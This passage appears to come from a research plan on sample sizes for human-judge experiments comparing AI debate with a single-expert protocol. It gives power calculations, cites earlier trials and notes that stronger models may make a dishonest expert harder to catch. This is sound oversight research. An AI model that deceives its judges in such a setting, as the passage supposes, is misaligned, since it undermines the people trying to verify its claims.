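To detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments in each group is

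*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

That is about 1,100 per group, or 4,400 for all four. Khan and colleagues had about 240 per protocol. Carro and colleagues compared debate with a single expert using groups of 92 and 80 people, which can reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more.

Some of the most interesting comparisons need more than 1,100 judgments per group. At that size, only 550 judgments concern true claims and 550 concern false ones, so the experiment could detect only changes of about seven or eight points or more in either acceptance rate. Detecting a five-point change would take about 2,200 judgments per group. It would take the same number to test whether taking part helps judges five points more with one expert than with two, which is roughly the difference hinted at in the earlier experiment.

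The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent. If each judge made ten judgments that were slightly correlated (0.05), the requirement would rise by 45%, to about 1,600 per group. Using the same several hundred questions in all four groups would keep a few unusual questions from deciding the result.

The choice of expert matters as much as the sample size. Most published trials with human judges used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained were small even for 2024. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models probably contradict themselves less and find better evidence, which could make a single dishonest expert harder to catch and an honest opponent more useful. The earlier results suggest both effects but don't show how large either would be now.

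Newer models may refuse to defend a falsehood, or give up partway. Researchers should count those sessions and report results with and without them. If models concede more often when they are wrong, leaving the sessions out would hide a real advantage of arguing for the truth. But including them would make judges seem more accurate than they would be against a system that does lie.

If each judgment took 15 minutes, the basic version of the experiment would need about 1,100 hours of judges' time, compared with the 150 hours Wen and colleagues used.
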